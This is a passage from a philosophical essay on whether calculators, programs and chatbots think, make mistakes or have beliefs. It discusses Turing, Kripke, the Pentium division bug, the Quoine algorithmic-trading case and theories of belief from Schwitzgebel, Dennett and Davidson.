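Rapaport accepts Hauser's conclusion only in a thin sense, which he calls "minimal". In the maximal sense, which requires all or most mental abilities, he denies that the calculator thinks, partly because it can't set its own problems or interpret its own answers. He compares the minimal claim to saying that thermostats have beliefs, which he also accepts only in "a very weak sense" of the word. He then imagines ever simpler calculators, down to a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other. He suspects that the boundary of thought lies between devices that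 carry out a procedure and texts that record a result.

Hauser denied that "think" has two senses. Lake Michigan contains far more water than a glass does, but both contain water in the same sense, and he supposed that he and his cat think in the same sense. He is probably right about the word. If a laptop and a calculator add by the same procedure, it would be odd to deny that the calculator adds just because the laptop can also do other things. But Rapaport's distinction still matters, because it keeps us from concluding that the calculator has beliefs just because it thinks. In Hauser's sense, saying that the calculator thinks means only that it has some mental ability, and calculating may be the only one it has.

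### A calculator, a database and a robot

The four philosophers disagree most clearly about particular machines. Suppose a calculator displays 12, a database contains only the Prolog line about dogs, and a robot stores the symbol DOG in its memory and backs away whenever a dog appears on its camera.

| | Dretske in 1985 | Searle | Hauser | Rapaport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | It doesn't add. People add with it. | It doesn't add, and it computes only relative to a user. | It adds, so it thinks. | It adds, so it thinks in a minimal sense. |
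| Database entry | It means nothing to the machine. | It means nothing to the machine. | The argument from numerals doesn't settle the matter. | One line is too little, but a rich network of symbols could be enough. |
| Robot | DOG can mean something to the robot. | DOG means nothing to the robot. | The link is more than a symbol needs. | DOG can mean something to the robot, given a suitable program. |

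We can compare the machines by asking whether their users could be wrong about what a symbol means, apart from misunderstanding what other people intended by it. The astronomer who read the calculator's 5 as a hundred thousand was not wrong, because she used the numerals in her own way and got a correct result. The strong form of premise 2 therefore looks right about the calculator's display, though perhaps not about an internal count of additions.

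It also looks right about the database. If its users agreed to read "dog" as "rose" and "animal" as "flower", the line would mean that roses are flowers, and nothing in the machine would make the old reading more correct. Rapaport holds that symbols can get meaning from their connections to other symbols, without any direct link to the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a symbol that represents kiwis because the machine connects it with symbols for "bird" and "flightless". A larger network would be harder to reinterpret, because every connection would have to make sense at once. But if none of the symbols has any link to the world, it is unclear why the network would be about kiwis rather than something else with the same pattern of connections.

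The robot is different because if its owners took DOG to mean "rose", they would expect it to back away from roses, but it would back away from dogs. Searle would say that the camera only supplies more symbols. He imagined the man in the Chinese Room also receiving digits that came, unknown to him, from a video camera. The digits would give him more work but no understanding. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that Searle had shown only that a man in a room is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world. Other links might be right, though Fodor admitted that nobody knew which ones. His reply is persuasive, because Searle's example is again about what the man understands, while the proposal was about the robot.

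A causal link still does not fix exactly what DOG means. A fox may set it off at dusk, and so would a good photograph of a dog. DOG could mean "dog", in which case the robot is wrong about the fox, or "dog or something that looks like one", in which case it is right. Dretske later decided that a correlation was not enough and that the symbol also needed the right history, such as a history of learning, which an engineer does not provide by simply wiring the camera to the symbol. But both of these readings concern what sets DOG off, while the owners' reading of it as "rose" does not. So, at least for this robot, people do not seem to be the only source of what its symbols mean.

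## Breakdowns, bugs and mistakes

If the symbol DOG means "dog", the robot that backs away from a fox at dusk has got something wrong. A defender of the tool argument can accept this, because under premise 4 a breakdown is not a mistake, and the conclusion assigns any other fault to the people who built or used the machine. But machines go wrong in several ways without breaking, and each has a different standard of correctness.

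### Turing's two kinds of error

People told Turing that a machine could never make mistakes, a complaint he found curious. He first interpreted it as a claim about his imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. On that reading, the machine's perfect arithmetic would give it away. Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately give wrong answers. A deliberate wrong answer, like a lie, is not a mistake. In a sample exchange earlier in his paper, someone asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about 30 seconds, receives the answer 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. Turing doesn't mention the discrepancy, but it may well be a joke for attentive readers.

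He then suggested that the complaint confuses "errors of functioning" with "errors of conclusion". An error of functioning happens when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently from its design. Philosophers usually ignore such faults and discuss abstract machines, which are mathematical fictions and by definition never break. Turing agreed that in this sense machines can never make mistakes. An error of conclusion happens when a machine outputs a false statement, which is possible only if the output has meaning. A machine designed only to type "0 = 1" repeatedly would make errors of conclusion without any error of functioning.

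His less perverse example was a machine that draws conclusions by scientific induction, or generalising from observed cases. He expected this method to give false results occasionally. Elsewhere in the paper he says most English children decide, from the people they have met, that everybody speaks English. Suppose a machine has records of 500 people in a Devon village, all English speakers, and prints "Everybody speaks English".

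Every part of this machine is working, and its programmer may have done nothing wrong. Any method that draws general conclusions has to go beyond its data, so it will sometimes go wrong. We could blame the operator for supplying only villagers from Devon, but even a well-chosen random sample is occasionally misleading. So the last clause of the tool argument, that the faults people find in computers belong to people, is false if it means that some person must have made a mistake. This doesn't refute premise 2, though, since a defender can still say that the printed sentence is false only because English speakers give it a meaning.

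### Six kinds of error

Turing's distinction leaves out a good deal. In *Miscomputation*, Fresco and Primiero (2013) argue that malfunction, as philosophers of technology use the word, is only one way a computation can go wrong. For the tool argument, it helps to separate six kinds of error, which can be illustrated with a post office machine that weighs parcels and prints the postage.

| Kind of error | Example | Standard that it violates |
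|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | A cracked sensor makes a 3 kg parcel register as 2 kg. | What the makers built the machine to do |
| Design fault | Every machine overcharges for a parcel of exactly 2 kg, because a programmer wrote "less than 2" instead of "up to 2". | What the makers or users want from the machine |
| Wrong input | A clerk presses "France" for a parcel to Finland. | The facts that the machine needs for the job |
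| Misuse | A clerk weighs a letter on a scale that can't register anything so light. | The purpose that the makers intended or that custom accepts |
| Misrepresentation | The display reads 2 kg, but the parcel weighs 3 kg. | The parcel's actual weight, given what the display means |
| Mistake | The clerk believes that the parcel for Finland is going to France. | The truth of what the clerk believes |

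These kinds overlap. The cracked sensor is a malfunction that also causes the misrepresentation on the display. Pressing "France" is usually the clerk's mistake, even if her finger slipped, because she failed to do what she was trying to do. But if she pressed it deliberately, to save a friend some postage, the input would be wrong even though she had made no mistake.

Misrepresentation is the kind of failure most easily confused with a mistake. A map that shows a bridge where there is none misrepresents the river, but nobody thinks the map is mistaken, because it has only derived meaning, the meaning people give it. Philosophers who stress learning suggest that some machines have states with original meaning, which doesn't depend on people's interpretation. If so, those states could misrepresent the world even if nobody read them. Even then, a misrepresentation would be the machine's mistake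 only if the machine believed it.

### Whether software can break

A bug can make a program useless, but it is less clear that the program itself has failed. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) argues that software can't fail the way a car can.

They divide artefact failures into two kinds. An artefact *dysfunctions* if it does its job less reliably or less well than people can justifiably expect from things of its type. For example, a starter motor with a few missing teeth dysfunctions because it sometimes fails to start the car, though it usually works. An artefact *misfunctions* if it can do its job but normal use also has an unwanted side effect that its makers could have avoided. One model of film camera, for example, took good pictures but overheated and could burn the photographer. A petrol car's exhaust is also unwanted, but they don't count it as a misfunction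 as long as no comparable car can run without it. Neither term applies to misuse, so a telephone neither dysfunctions nor misfunctions when it fails to hold a door open.

A starter motor with missing teeth is worse than other motors of the same model. But two copies of a program contain the same instructions, so neither can be less reliable than the other unless the hardware is at fault. Floridi and colleagues conclude that a copy of a program can't dysfunction. They imagine a programmer who wants to multiply x by y but accidentally writes x + y. For 2 and 2 the program returns 4, as intended, but for 3 and 4 it returns 7 instead of 12. In their view, the copy on her computer is not malfunctioning, because it adds correctly and every other copy does the same. They attribute the error to the designer. If the error comes from the compiler, the software that translates her code into machine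 instructions, then by the same reasoning the compiler's designer is at fault.

They treat side effects in a similar way. In 2008 a patch for the online game EVE Online used a file with the same name as the one that tells the operating system how to start, and several thousand computers would not start up. Every copy of the patch had this flaw, so there was no normal copy compared with which the others misfunctioned. A whole type of program can misfunction in a loose sense if a rival program does the same job without the side effect. They imagine a version of Microsoft Word that restarts whenever someone switches to a right-to-left language and indents the text, while a competing word processor does not. But they doubt that even this is a genuine malfunction, because it always comes down to an error in the design or specification.

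Much of this follows from defining dysfunction by comparison with other things of the same type. The authors accept that if every camera of a certain model failed to take pictures, the model would be badly designed but no single camera would be dysfunctional. So programs are peculiar mainly in that their copies don't wear out. The program written as x + y still has something wrong with it. If x + y were the only standard, there would be no bug to fix, but a customer who paid for multiplication could fairly ask for her money back. The authors can agree with her, because they judge the design against the specification.

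de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reject the claim that every software failure without a hardware failure is a design error. They argue that it makes two false assumptions, that software engineers have complete control over what a machine does and that a program is a self-contained unit. Their first objection is that software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault in it reliably. This seems weak, since an error that nobody can find may still be an error. They are more convincing when they point out that many people and processes contribute to writing and running a program, so that its performance can vary without a hardware failure or a design error. Suppose a weather app works well until another company changes the format of the data that it supplies. Each company's software may do what its designers wanted, and yet the app shows the wrong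 temperature. de Haas and Houkes conclude that there is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why, or who could have anticipated it.

Even if software cannot break, it can be wrong. Floridi and colleagues ask whether a program performs its function, and Turing's induction machine performs its function even when it prints the false conclusion that everybody speaks English.

### Kripke and the slipping gear

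The philosopher Saul Kripke gave a deeper reason for thinking that a machine's errors depend on people. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), he asked what makes it true that someone means addition by the word "plus". One answer he considered is that she could build a machine that embodies the function she means. Kripke objected that real machines break, as when their gears slip or their wires melt. We can't tell whether a slipping gear is a fault by looking at the machine alone, because that depends on what its designer intended. Another designer might have wanted the gear to slip, and then the same machine would be working perfectly.

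Kripke described a function called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum for small numbers and 5 for larger ones. Suppose two mechanical calculators are physically identical, and in both, any number above 100 makes a gear slip so that the display shows 5. When they are given 120 + 3, the first calculator is wrong, because its designer wanted it to add, but the second is right, because its designer wanted it to compute quus for a book of puzzles. An engineer couldn't discover this difference by taking the calculators apart.

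In the example of the soft-drink machine that moved to Panama, the owners' purposes determined which coins were correct. On Kripke's view, the designers' intentions similarly determine whether a machine works at all. If he is right, people determine whether a machine is working or broken, as well as what its display means, which would strongly support premise 2.

Philip Goff, in *Can Calculators Add?*, draws the more sweeping conclusion that no calculator definitely adds. He imagines a calculator that can't handle numbers above 100. Nothing it does distinguishes plus from quus, so he argues that there is no fact about which one it computes, and every calculator has some limit of this kind. A reader commented on the post that engineers can examine the mechanism as well as the answers. This is a fair reply to Goff, since a mechanism can rule out many functions. But it doesn't answer Kripke,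 because the slipping gear is part of the mechanism, and examining it won't reveal whether anyone wanted it to slip.

Kripke's argument supports the tool argument less than it seems to, because his puzzle was originally about people. If the first designer has never added a number above 100, all her past sums fit quus as well as plus. Kripke's imaginary sceptic says that nothing in her behaviour or her brain makes it true that she intended one and not the other. If the sceptic is right, her intention has no definite content, so it can't give the calculator a definite standard. Goff avoids this result by insisting that he is definitely adding when he does mathematics. He infers that mathematical thought is not reducible to the physical functioning of the brain. Someone who uses the puzzle to show that machines have no standards of their own must therefore explain how people escape it, and many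 philosophers would reject Goff's explanation.

Designers' intentions also can't be the only source of such standards. Nobody designed the human heart, yet a heart that stops pumping has failed. Floridi and colleagues quote the philosopher Karen Neander's explanation that a biological part malfunctions when it cannot do what it was selected for. So natural selection may also determine what counts as a breakdown.

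### The Pentium's missing table entries

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor in Virginia, noticed that his computer was getting some divisions slightly wrong. He traced the problem to the processor, Intel's new Pentium. The best-known example of the error is 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727.

Correct quotient: 1.33382045

Pentium's quotient: 1.33373907

The two figures differ from the fifth significant digit onwards. Multiplying the Pentium's unrounded quotient by 3,145,727 gives 4,195,579, which is 256 too small.

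The Pentium divided much as a schoolchild does long division, working out one digit of the answer at a time and subtracting the corresponding multiple of the divisor. To choose each digit quickly, it used the leading digits of the divisor and of the current remainder to look up a value in a table built into the chip. The possible values were −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the negative ones allowed later steps to correct an earlier digit that was slightly too high. Five of the 1,066 entries that should have been in the table were missing, and the circuit returned 0 for them instead of 2. A division that used one of these entries subtracted nothing when it should have subtracted twice the divisor, and later steps could not correct the error. Most divisions never used the missing entries, so most users never saw a wrong answer.

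Intel explained that an error in the script engineers had used to transfer the table into the chip's design had left the entries out. At first it offered replacements only to customers who could show that they needed accurate division. After a public outcry, it offered them to every owner and set aside 475 million dollars to cover the cost.

| Definition | Does it apply to the wrong quotient? |
|---|---|
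| Malfunction | No. Nothing in the chip had broken, and it matched its faulty layout. |
| Dysfunction, as Floridi and colleagues define it | No, by comparison with other chips of the same version. Yes, by comparison with processors in general. |
| Design fault | Yes. Intel wanted a chip that divided correctly. |
| Wrong input or misuse | No. The user entered the right numbers, and division is a normal use. |
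| Misrepresentation | Yes, for anyone who reads the output as the quotient. Premise 2 implies that it was not one for the chip itself. |
| Mistake | Yes, by the engineers who thought the table was complete and by any user who trusted the answer. |

This is close to an ideal case for the tool argument. Every standard in the table comes from someone's wishes or beliefs, and the error goes back to a script a person wrote. Kripke's point also applies, since the same circuit would be faultless if Intel had wanted a chip that got a few divisions wrong.

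Still, Intel decided only that the chip was for dividing, and given that purpose, 1.33373907 was wrong as a matter of arithmetic. Very likely nobody at Intel had ever worked out this particular quotient, and no decision by the company could have made the Pentium's answer correct. So premise 2 needs some care, because people determine which of a calculator's outputs are right only in the sense that they choose the question, as a teacher does for a child. If the tool argument is right, the Pentium, unlike the child, had no view about the answer.

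### Thirteen trades in Singapore

Courts sometimes have to decide who made a mistake when only machines were involved. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal heard what was, as far as the judges knew, the first case in which a party had tried to undo contracts made by algorithms because of one side's mistake.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own program placed most of the standing offers there, using prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program to match. The program could no longer fetch outside prices, so it stopped offering to trade ether for bitcoin, and offers ran low over the next six days. On 19 April the exchange's system calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay it. As designed, it automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best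 price available.

That price came from B2C2, a trading company. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost all of its software, which normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen had foreseen that there might be too few orders, so he added a fallback price to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He began with a very high number, then reduced it to 50 bitcoin for one ether, and finally to 10. The market price on the day was about 0.04 bitcoin.

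The result was 13 trades at 9.99999 or 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine relied on the law of unilateral mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. But no person on either side knew about these trades until they were over. If courts considered only what people knew at the moment of sale, anyone who traded by algorithm could take advantage of other people's mistakes without legally knowing about them.

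In 2019, the trial judge solved this problem by looking to the programmer. He compared the software to a kitchen blender, where the relevant intention is that of the person who put in the ingredients and switched it on. With a robot or a trading program, he thought, the relevant person is the programmer, who made it work as it did. The majority on appeal agreed, reasoning that a deterministic program can do only what it has been programmed to do, so a court has to work backwards from the output to the programmer's state of mind. They also counted anything that the programmer, or whoever was running the program, learned before the contract was made. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* notes that the trial judge had considered only the time when the program was written. The change matters because a programmer might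 discover other people's errors later and let the program keep profiting from them.

The majority asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that his fallback offers "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake", and whether he was trying to exploit this. They found that he was not, as he had thought such trades unlikely and had never considered the forced purchases that led to them. The majority added that the buyers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would not fail. They had not been mistaken about the price as a term of the contract, because both sides' algorithms had arrived at it exactly as intended. Quoine had therefore broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling the trades.

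Jonathan Mance dissented. He agreed that there was no ordinary mistake about a term, because the computers had operated "mechanistically" and blindly. But he thought that any human trader who saw these prices would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong. Boonen did see this, and the next morning he sent Quoine an email with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance would have asked what B2C2 would have thought if it had known the circumstances as the trades took place. He held that a court could set the trades aside, since both sides recognised the error as soon as they saw it and nobody else had yet come to depend on the trades. The majority called this inquiry artificial. It held that the parties had chosen to trade without a last look at the terms, and that what Boonen realised the next day came too late to be relevant.

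Mance's view seems fairer to the buyers, while the majority's makes it easier for traders to know their legal position. Both relied on a human state of mind rather than any knowledge in the software. This was either the programmer's real state of mind or the one a trader would have had on seeing the prices. In that respect the case fits the tool argument well, but the judges were deciding who should bear a loss and did not need to decide what a belief is.

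### When the programmer knows nothing relevant

The court's method depends on whether a person chose the rule that produced the output. The majority's reasoning instead depends on the program being deterministic, which they took to mean that it will do just what it was programmed to do and cannot develop its own responses to varying conditions. The spam neuron is deterministic once its weights are fixed, but a court that examined its programmer's state of mind would find no view about the word "prize". A trading program that chose at random between two prices would not be deterministic, but the programmer who wrote in both prices could tell a court why they were there.

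The trial judge expected the law to develop as such disputes arose, particularly where a computer creates artificial intelligence and could be said to "have a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on unilateral mistake in Singapore, asks whose mental state should count when a company makes a contract through a non-deterministic AI and no human is involved at the time. The Court of Appeal did not need to answer this question, which still seems to be open.

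Later developments have mostly avoided it. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website had wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The claim was for negligence, so the tribunal didn't need to find that anyone knew the information was false. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The United Nations' Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which countries may choose to adopt, also puts less weight on the programmer. It generally attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system, but the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not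 reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. This is closer to Mance's approach than to the majority's.

The Law Commission of England and Wales discussed the wider problem in *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper that makes no proposals for reform. The Commission warns that the autonomy of AI systems could mean that no person is liable for some harms, and it raises the possibility of giving some systems legal personality so that they could be liable themselves. This wouldn't settle whether they have beliefs. Companies already have legal personality, and nobody infers from this that a company has a mind apart from the people who run it.

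A small change to the facts of *Quoine* shows why the question is hard to avoid forever. Suppose B2C2 had used a trained network that had learned to raise its prices whenever a pattern of vanishing orders indicated that a rival's pricing program had failed. Boonen would have known nothing about this pattern, but the network would have contained a state that responded to the failure and made B2C2 money from it. A court could simply hold the company responsible for its machine. But if the law still required somebody to have known of the mistake, the only candidate would be the network, and it would be a serious one only if such a state could amount to a belief.

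## What it takes to have a belief

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, and whether a trading network's response to a rival's failure could count as one depends on the answer. Premise 3 of the tool argument requires a belief's content and standard of correctness to be the believer's own, but it leaves open what else a state needs to be a belief.

Four examples help to compare the main accounts of belief. One is a thermostat with a metal strip that bends as the room cools, eventually closing a switch that turns on the heating. The others are a chess program, a dog that digs where it buried a bone, and a chatbot that answers "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France. Nearly everyone thinks the thermostat has no beliefs, and most people think the dog has some. An account of belief can depart from these judgements, but only for a good reason.

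### Inner representations

Many philosophers and cognitive scientists think a belief is a representation inside the believer. On this account, a woman believes there is milk in the fridge if she has an inner state with that content and the state plays the right role. Evidence must be able to produce or remove the state, and the state must combine with her other beliefs in reasoning and with her desires in action. The role matters because a desire can have the same content. If she believes there is milk in the fridge, she goes there when she is thirsty, but if she only wants there to be milk in it, she goes to the shop.

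The thermostat fails this test. The bend in its strip depends on the temperature, but the strip can only close the switch. The bend is as much an order to heat the room as a report that the room is cold, and nothing in the device could use the report for any other purpose.

A chess program comes closer to having a belief. It stores the position of the pieces, updates this record after every move and uses it to work out where each of its options would lead. A program that tries to lose could use the same record equally well, just as a father letting his daughter win would still use his beliefs about the position. So the record plays part of a belief's role. It is less clear that the record itself is about chess. Haugeland's domino game matched peg solitaire move for move, and a defender of premise 2 could say that the record is about chess, rather than another game with the same structure,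 only because of its users.

On the representational account, we can't tell whether the dog or the chatbot has beliefs until we find out what is inside it. Goldstein and Levinstein, who understand belief as an inner representation together with dispositions to act, think the data on language models are not decisive. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes that a belief-like state in a network should meet criteria of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Experiments on language models can test for such states.

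One difficulty for the representational account is that people have many beliefs they have probably never stored. The woman with the milk believes that her fridge is smaller than Belgium, though she may never have thought about it. Defenders reply that she can work it out from what she has stored. That reply doesn't cover an example of Dennett's, in which a programmer says of a rival's chess program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark may be true, and useful to the program's next opponent. But the program stores no such rule and couldn't derive one, because it has no general claims about queens to derive it from. Defenders of the account therefore have to say that the remark isn't literally true.

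### Patterns of dispositions

The queen example leads some philosophers to think that a belief consists in what the believer tends to do. Schwitzgebel defends a view of this kind in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. He holds that to believe something is to have a certain pattern of dispositions, or tendencies to act, feel and think in certain ways in certain circumstances.

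Schwitzgebel's example is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who believes this will normally say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them, and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. She may keep quiet to spare the friend's feelings, or even wear dungarees to put off a suitor, so no finite list captures the whole pattern. But if the pattern holds reliably across many situations, she has the belief, whatever her brain is like. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain explains her outgoing tendencies, but being an extravert consists in having those tendencies, so someone with the same tendencies and a very different brain would be just as extraverted.

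Schwitzgebel supports this with a story about two friends. Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Jordan has all the same tendencies, but his inner structure is so unusual that a strict theorist says he only "schmelieves" it. People would want a word for what Trina and Jordan have in common, and they would use it most of the time, for example when choosing birthday presents. Schwitzgebel suspects that "believe" was that word all along, or should have been.

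The story is persuasive as long as Jordan is otherwise like a person. Ned Block imagined a harder case, a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. There are far too many conversations for anyone to build it, but it would tend to say what a believer would say, just by looking up replies. It seems wrong to say that such a machine believes what it prints. If it is wrong, then whether a system has beliefs depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

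Schwitzgebel has a partial answer, because his pattern includes tendencies to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised. People in dreamless sleep still have beliefs on his view, because a sleeper would still be surprised if somebody woke her and told her that Paris is in Belgium. But a system with no experiences at all would be at best an in-between case of a believer. He argues that people who ask what a friend believes want to know about her inner life as well as her behaviour. That is true of friends, but someone who asks what a guard dog or a rival's trading program has noticed may care only about what it will do next. Schwitzgebel has no strong objection to a version of his account that counts only behaviour.

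A belief needs many tendencies, and the thermostat has only one or two. The chess program has many, but only within the game. The dog has much of the required pattern, since it will dig for the bone, guard the spot and look elsewhere if the bone is gone. On Schwitzgebel's preferred version, whether the chatbot has beliefs depends on whether it is conscious, and he reports that scientific and popular opinion strongly favour the view that AI systems are not yet meaningfully conscious. He expects this consensus to break down, perhaps soon, and thinks no new one will replace it for a long time.

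Premise 3 is compatible with this account. The pattern determines what the believer believes, so nobody has to interpret her. Schwitzgebel adds that a believer's history does not matter in itself, which conflicts with theories that ground content in learning.

### The intentional stance

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett argued that a believer is just something whose behaviour people can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent. He called this approach the intentional stance. People who take it work out what the thing ought to believe and want, given its situation and purposes, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett also described two other ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, people apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, they assume that it will work as designed, as they do when they set an alarm clock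 without knowing how it works.

Philosophers call views of this kind interpretationism or interpretivism. Dung and Thormann (2026) quote a general definition from Chalmers, in which a system has a belief if it is "behaviorally interpretable" as having that belief under an appropriate interpretation scheme.

The chess program is the standard example of the intentional stance working. A human opponent can't trace the program's millions of calculations during a game, but she can assume that it knows where the pieces are and wants to win. If she leaves her queen undefended, she can expect to lose it.

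John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, wrote in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. He allowed his thermostat only three: that the room is too hot, too cold or all right. He admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, but thought the simple case made it clearer what ascribing beliefs involves. Searle replied that the study of the mind starts from certain facts, including that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. He thought a theory that denies this is false.

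A common objection to interpretationism is still that it counts too many things as having beliefs. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that it ascribes mental states too freely to artificial systems. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that some versions might imply that thermometers have beliefs, but that interpretationists like Dennett avoid this by requiring that talk of beliefs explain a thing better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact would. Dennett's example of something that fails this test is a lectern. One could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but this predicts nothing that people didn't already expect of it.

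This condition seems to exclude the thermostat too. Anyone who knows that the strip closes a switch below 18 degrees can predict everything that could be predicted from the three beliefs McCarthy ascribed to it, and also what will happen when the strip rusts. But what counts as a better explanation may depend on who needs it. A being that could calculate the path of every particle would not need to treat people or chess programs as believers. Dennett replied that such a being would miss something real. A woman can order shares by telephone, by letter or in person, and the physics is different each time, but someone who knows what she believes and wants can see what these cases have in common. The reply works well for people and fairly well for chess programs, which can also reach the same result by many different moves.

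Interpretationism ties content to interpretation, so it may seem to contradict premise 3. Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, describes a strict version on which a system that nobody interprets has no contentful states. Dennett, by contrast, requires that someone could predict the system's behaviour. Someone who knew where a dog had buried its bone could predict its behaviour just as well on an uninhabited island as in a garden. If this predictability is enough for belief, then the dog's beliefs are its own in the sense that premise 3 requires, and so are a chess program's.

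Owners can still affect what a machine's states are about. Dennett pointed out that a thermostat's mechanism would regulate something else if somebody connected it to a different sensor and device. Moving it from a bedroom to a fish tank would turn "the room is too cold" into "the water is too cold", much as moving the soft-drink machine to Panama changed which coins were right. However, the owner makes this change by physically reconnecting the thermostat, not by interpreting it differently. Dennett thought that as engineers added more sensors and more ways to respond, the device would suit fewer surroundings, until its states were clearly about one particular environment. He did not think real belief began at any particular moment in this process.

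Language agents are programs that use a language model to make plans and act on them. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that, under all viable interpretationist theories and all theories that define belief by a narrow set of dispositions, these agents have beliefs and desires. The paper adds that, under many of these theories, so do some simpler systems that produce no language.

### A norm of truth

A novelist who imagines that London has sunk into the sea has made no mistake, but she would be wrong if she believed it. According to normativism, this difference is part of the nature of belief. On this view, it is correct to believe something if and only if it is true, and a state to which this norm did not apply would not be a belief.

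Normativists disagree about where the norm comes from. In a thesis evaluating normativism, Schnurr (2017) distinguishes versions about the state of belief from versions about the concept of belief. She also discusses views that appeal to the believer's aims or to the function of belief. If the norm comes from belief's function, a false belief may be defective in roughly the way that a heart is defective when it fails to pump.

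The philosopher Camila Hernandez Flowerman uses normativism to argue against machine belief. She divides theories of belief into three kinds: those that deny that belief has any norm, those that accept a norm only in a trivial or conceptual sense, and those that treat the norm as more substantial. She argues that if a theory of either of the last two kinds is right, language models cannot have beliefs because of how they are structured. This would be a strong result, because it would hold even if the norm of truth were just part of the definition of "belief".

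Some of a language model's states could be subject to a norm of truth even though its initial training rewards it for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. If a story says that the moon is made of cheese, the model does better by predicting "cheese" than "rock". But what shaped a state doesn't settle what standard applies to it, at least unless the state's function determines its standard. Children also learn to repeat what pleases their parents, and a man who believes that he sings well because the thought is pleasant is still wrong if he sings badly. A normativist could say instead that a believer must be able to follow the norm, by caring whether its beliefs are true. That would make it harder for a chatbot to qualify, but it might well exclude dogs too.

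Other philosophers deny that belief has a special norm. Papineau argues that accurate information is valuable in ordinary ways. A man who thinks his train leaves at nine when it leaves at eight will miss it, and a historian may want the truth about the Peasants' Revolt for its own sake. Neither case requires a norm that applies only to belief. This seems right about why truth matters to people, but a normativist can still say that a false belief is incorrect even when nobody cares about the subject.

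The tool argument doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. Premise 3 requires a standard of correctness, and truth can be that standard even if there is no duty to believe what is true. If the dog takes the bone to be under the apple tree when the bone is under the pear tree, the dog is wrong, whether or not it has violated a norm.

### Davidson and the idea of being wrong

Donald Davidson held a stricter view, that a creature can have beliefs only if it understands that they might be false. His argument, mainly in the papers *Thought and Talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982), goes roughly as follows.

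1. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
2. A creature has the concept of belief only if it grasps that things may not be as it takes them to be.
3. A creature can grasp this only if it has language.

Davidson therefore concluded that only creatures with language have beliefs. He directed the argument at animals, so on his view dogs have no beliefs because they have no language, however sensible their behaviour looks.

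*Donald Davidson*, a set of course notes from Florida State University, uses the hammer orchid to illustrate what it means to grasp an error. Part of this flower resembles a female wasp, and male wasps try to mate with it. The notes suggest that the wasp has no mistaken belief because it has no beliefs at all, and "just does what it does". By contrast, a person who greeted a waxwork as a friend could discover that he had been wrong. Davidson took surprise as evidence that someone can recognise such an error. If someone thinks there is a coin in his pocket and finds the pocket empty, his surprise involves realising that his belief was false.

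Davidson supported the premise about language by appealing to what he called triangulation, where two creatures respond to the same thing and to each other. The course notes give the example of two monkeys that scream when they see a lion. One evening, in poor light, one monkey responds to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other monkey now has an example of a wrong response, and over time such monkeys might develop a way to correct each other. A monkey on its own might be badly hurt if it mistook a lion for a gazelle, but on Davidson's view it could not get the idea that its response had been incorrect.

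Roskies objects that "concept of belief" can mean several things, and that no single meaning makes all the premises true. In a demanding sense, a child has the concept if she can understand that somebody else has a false belief. Psychologists test this by asking her where a person will look for a toy that was moved while he was away. On the usual view, children pass at about age four. But a child of two or three who says "I think the ball is under the bed" plainly has beliefs already, so having beliefs doesn't require the concept in this sense. Some researchers think even infants pass better tests. If they're right, the concept doesn't require language.

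In a weak sense, having the concept only means distinguishing how things are from how one expected them to be. This does not seem to require language either. Roskies cites experiments by the psychologist Karen Wynn in which five-month-old infants watched a toy go behind a screen and then saw a second toy join it. When the screen came down, they looked longer at one toy than at two. Monkeys also look longer when something violates their expectations.

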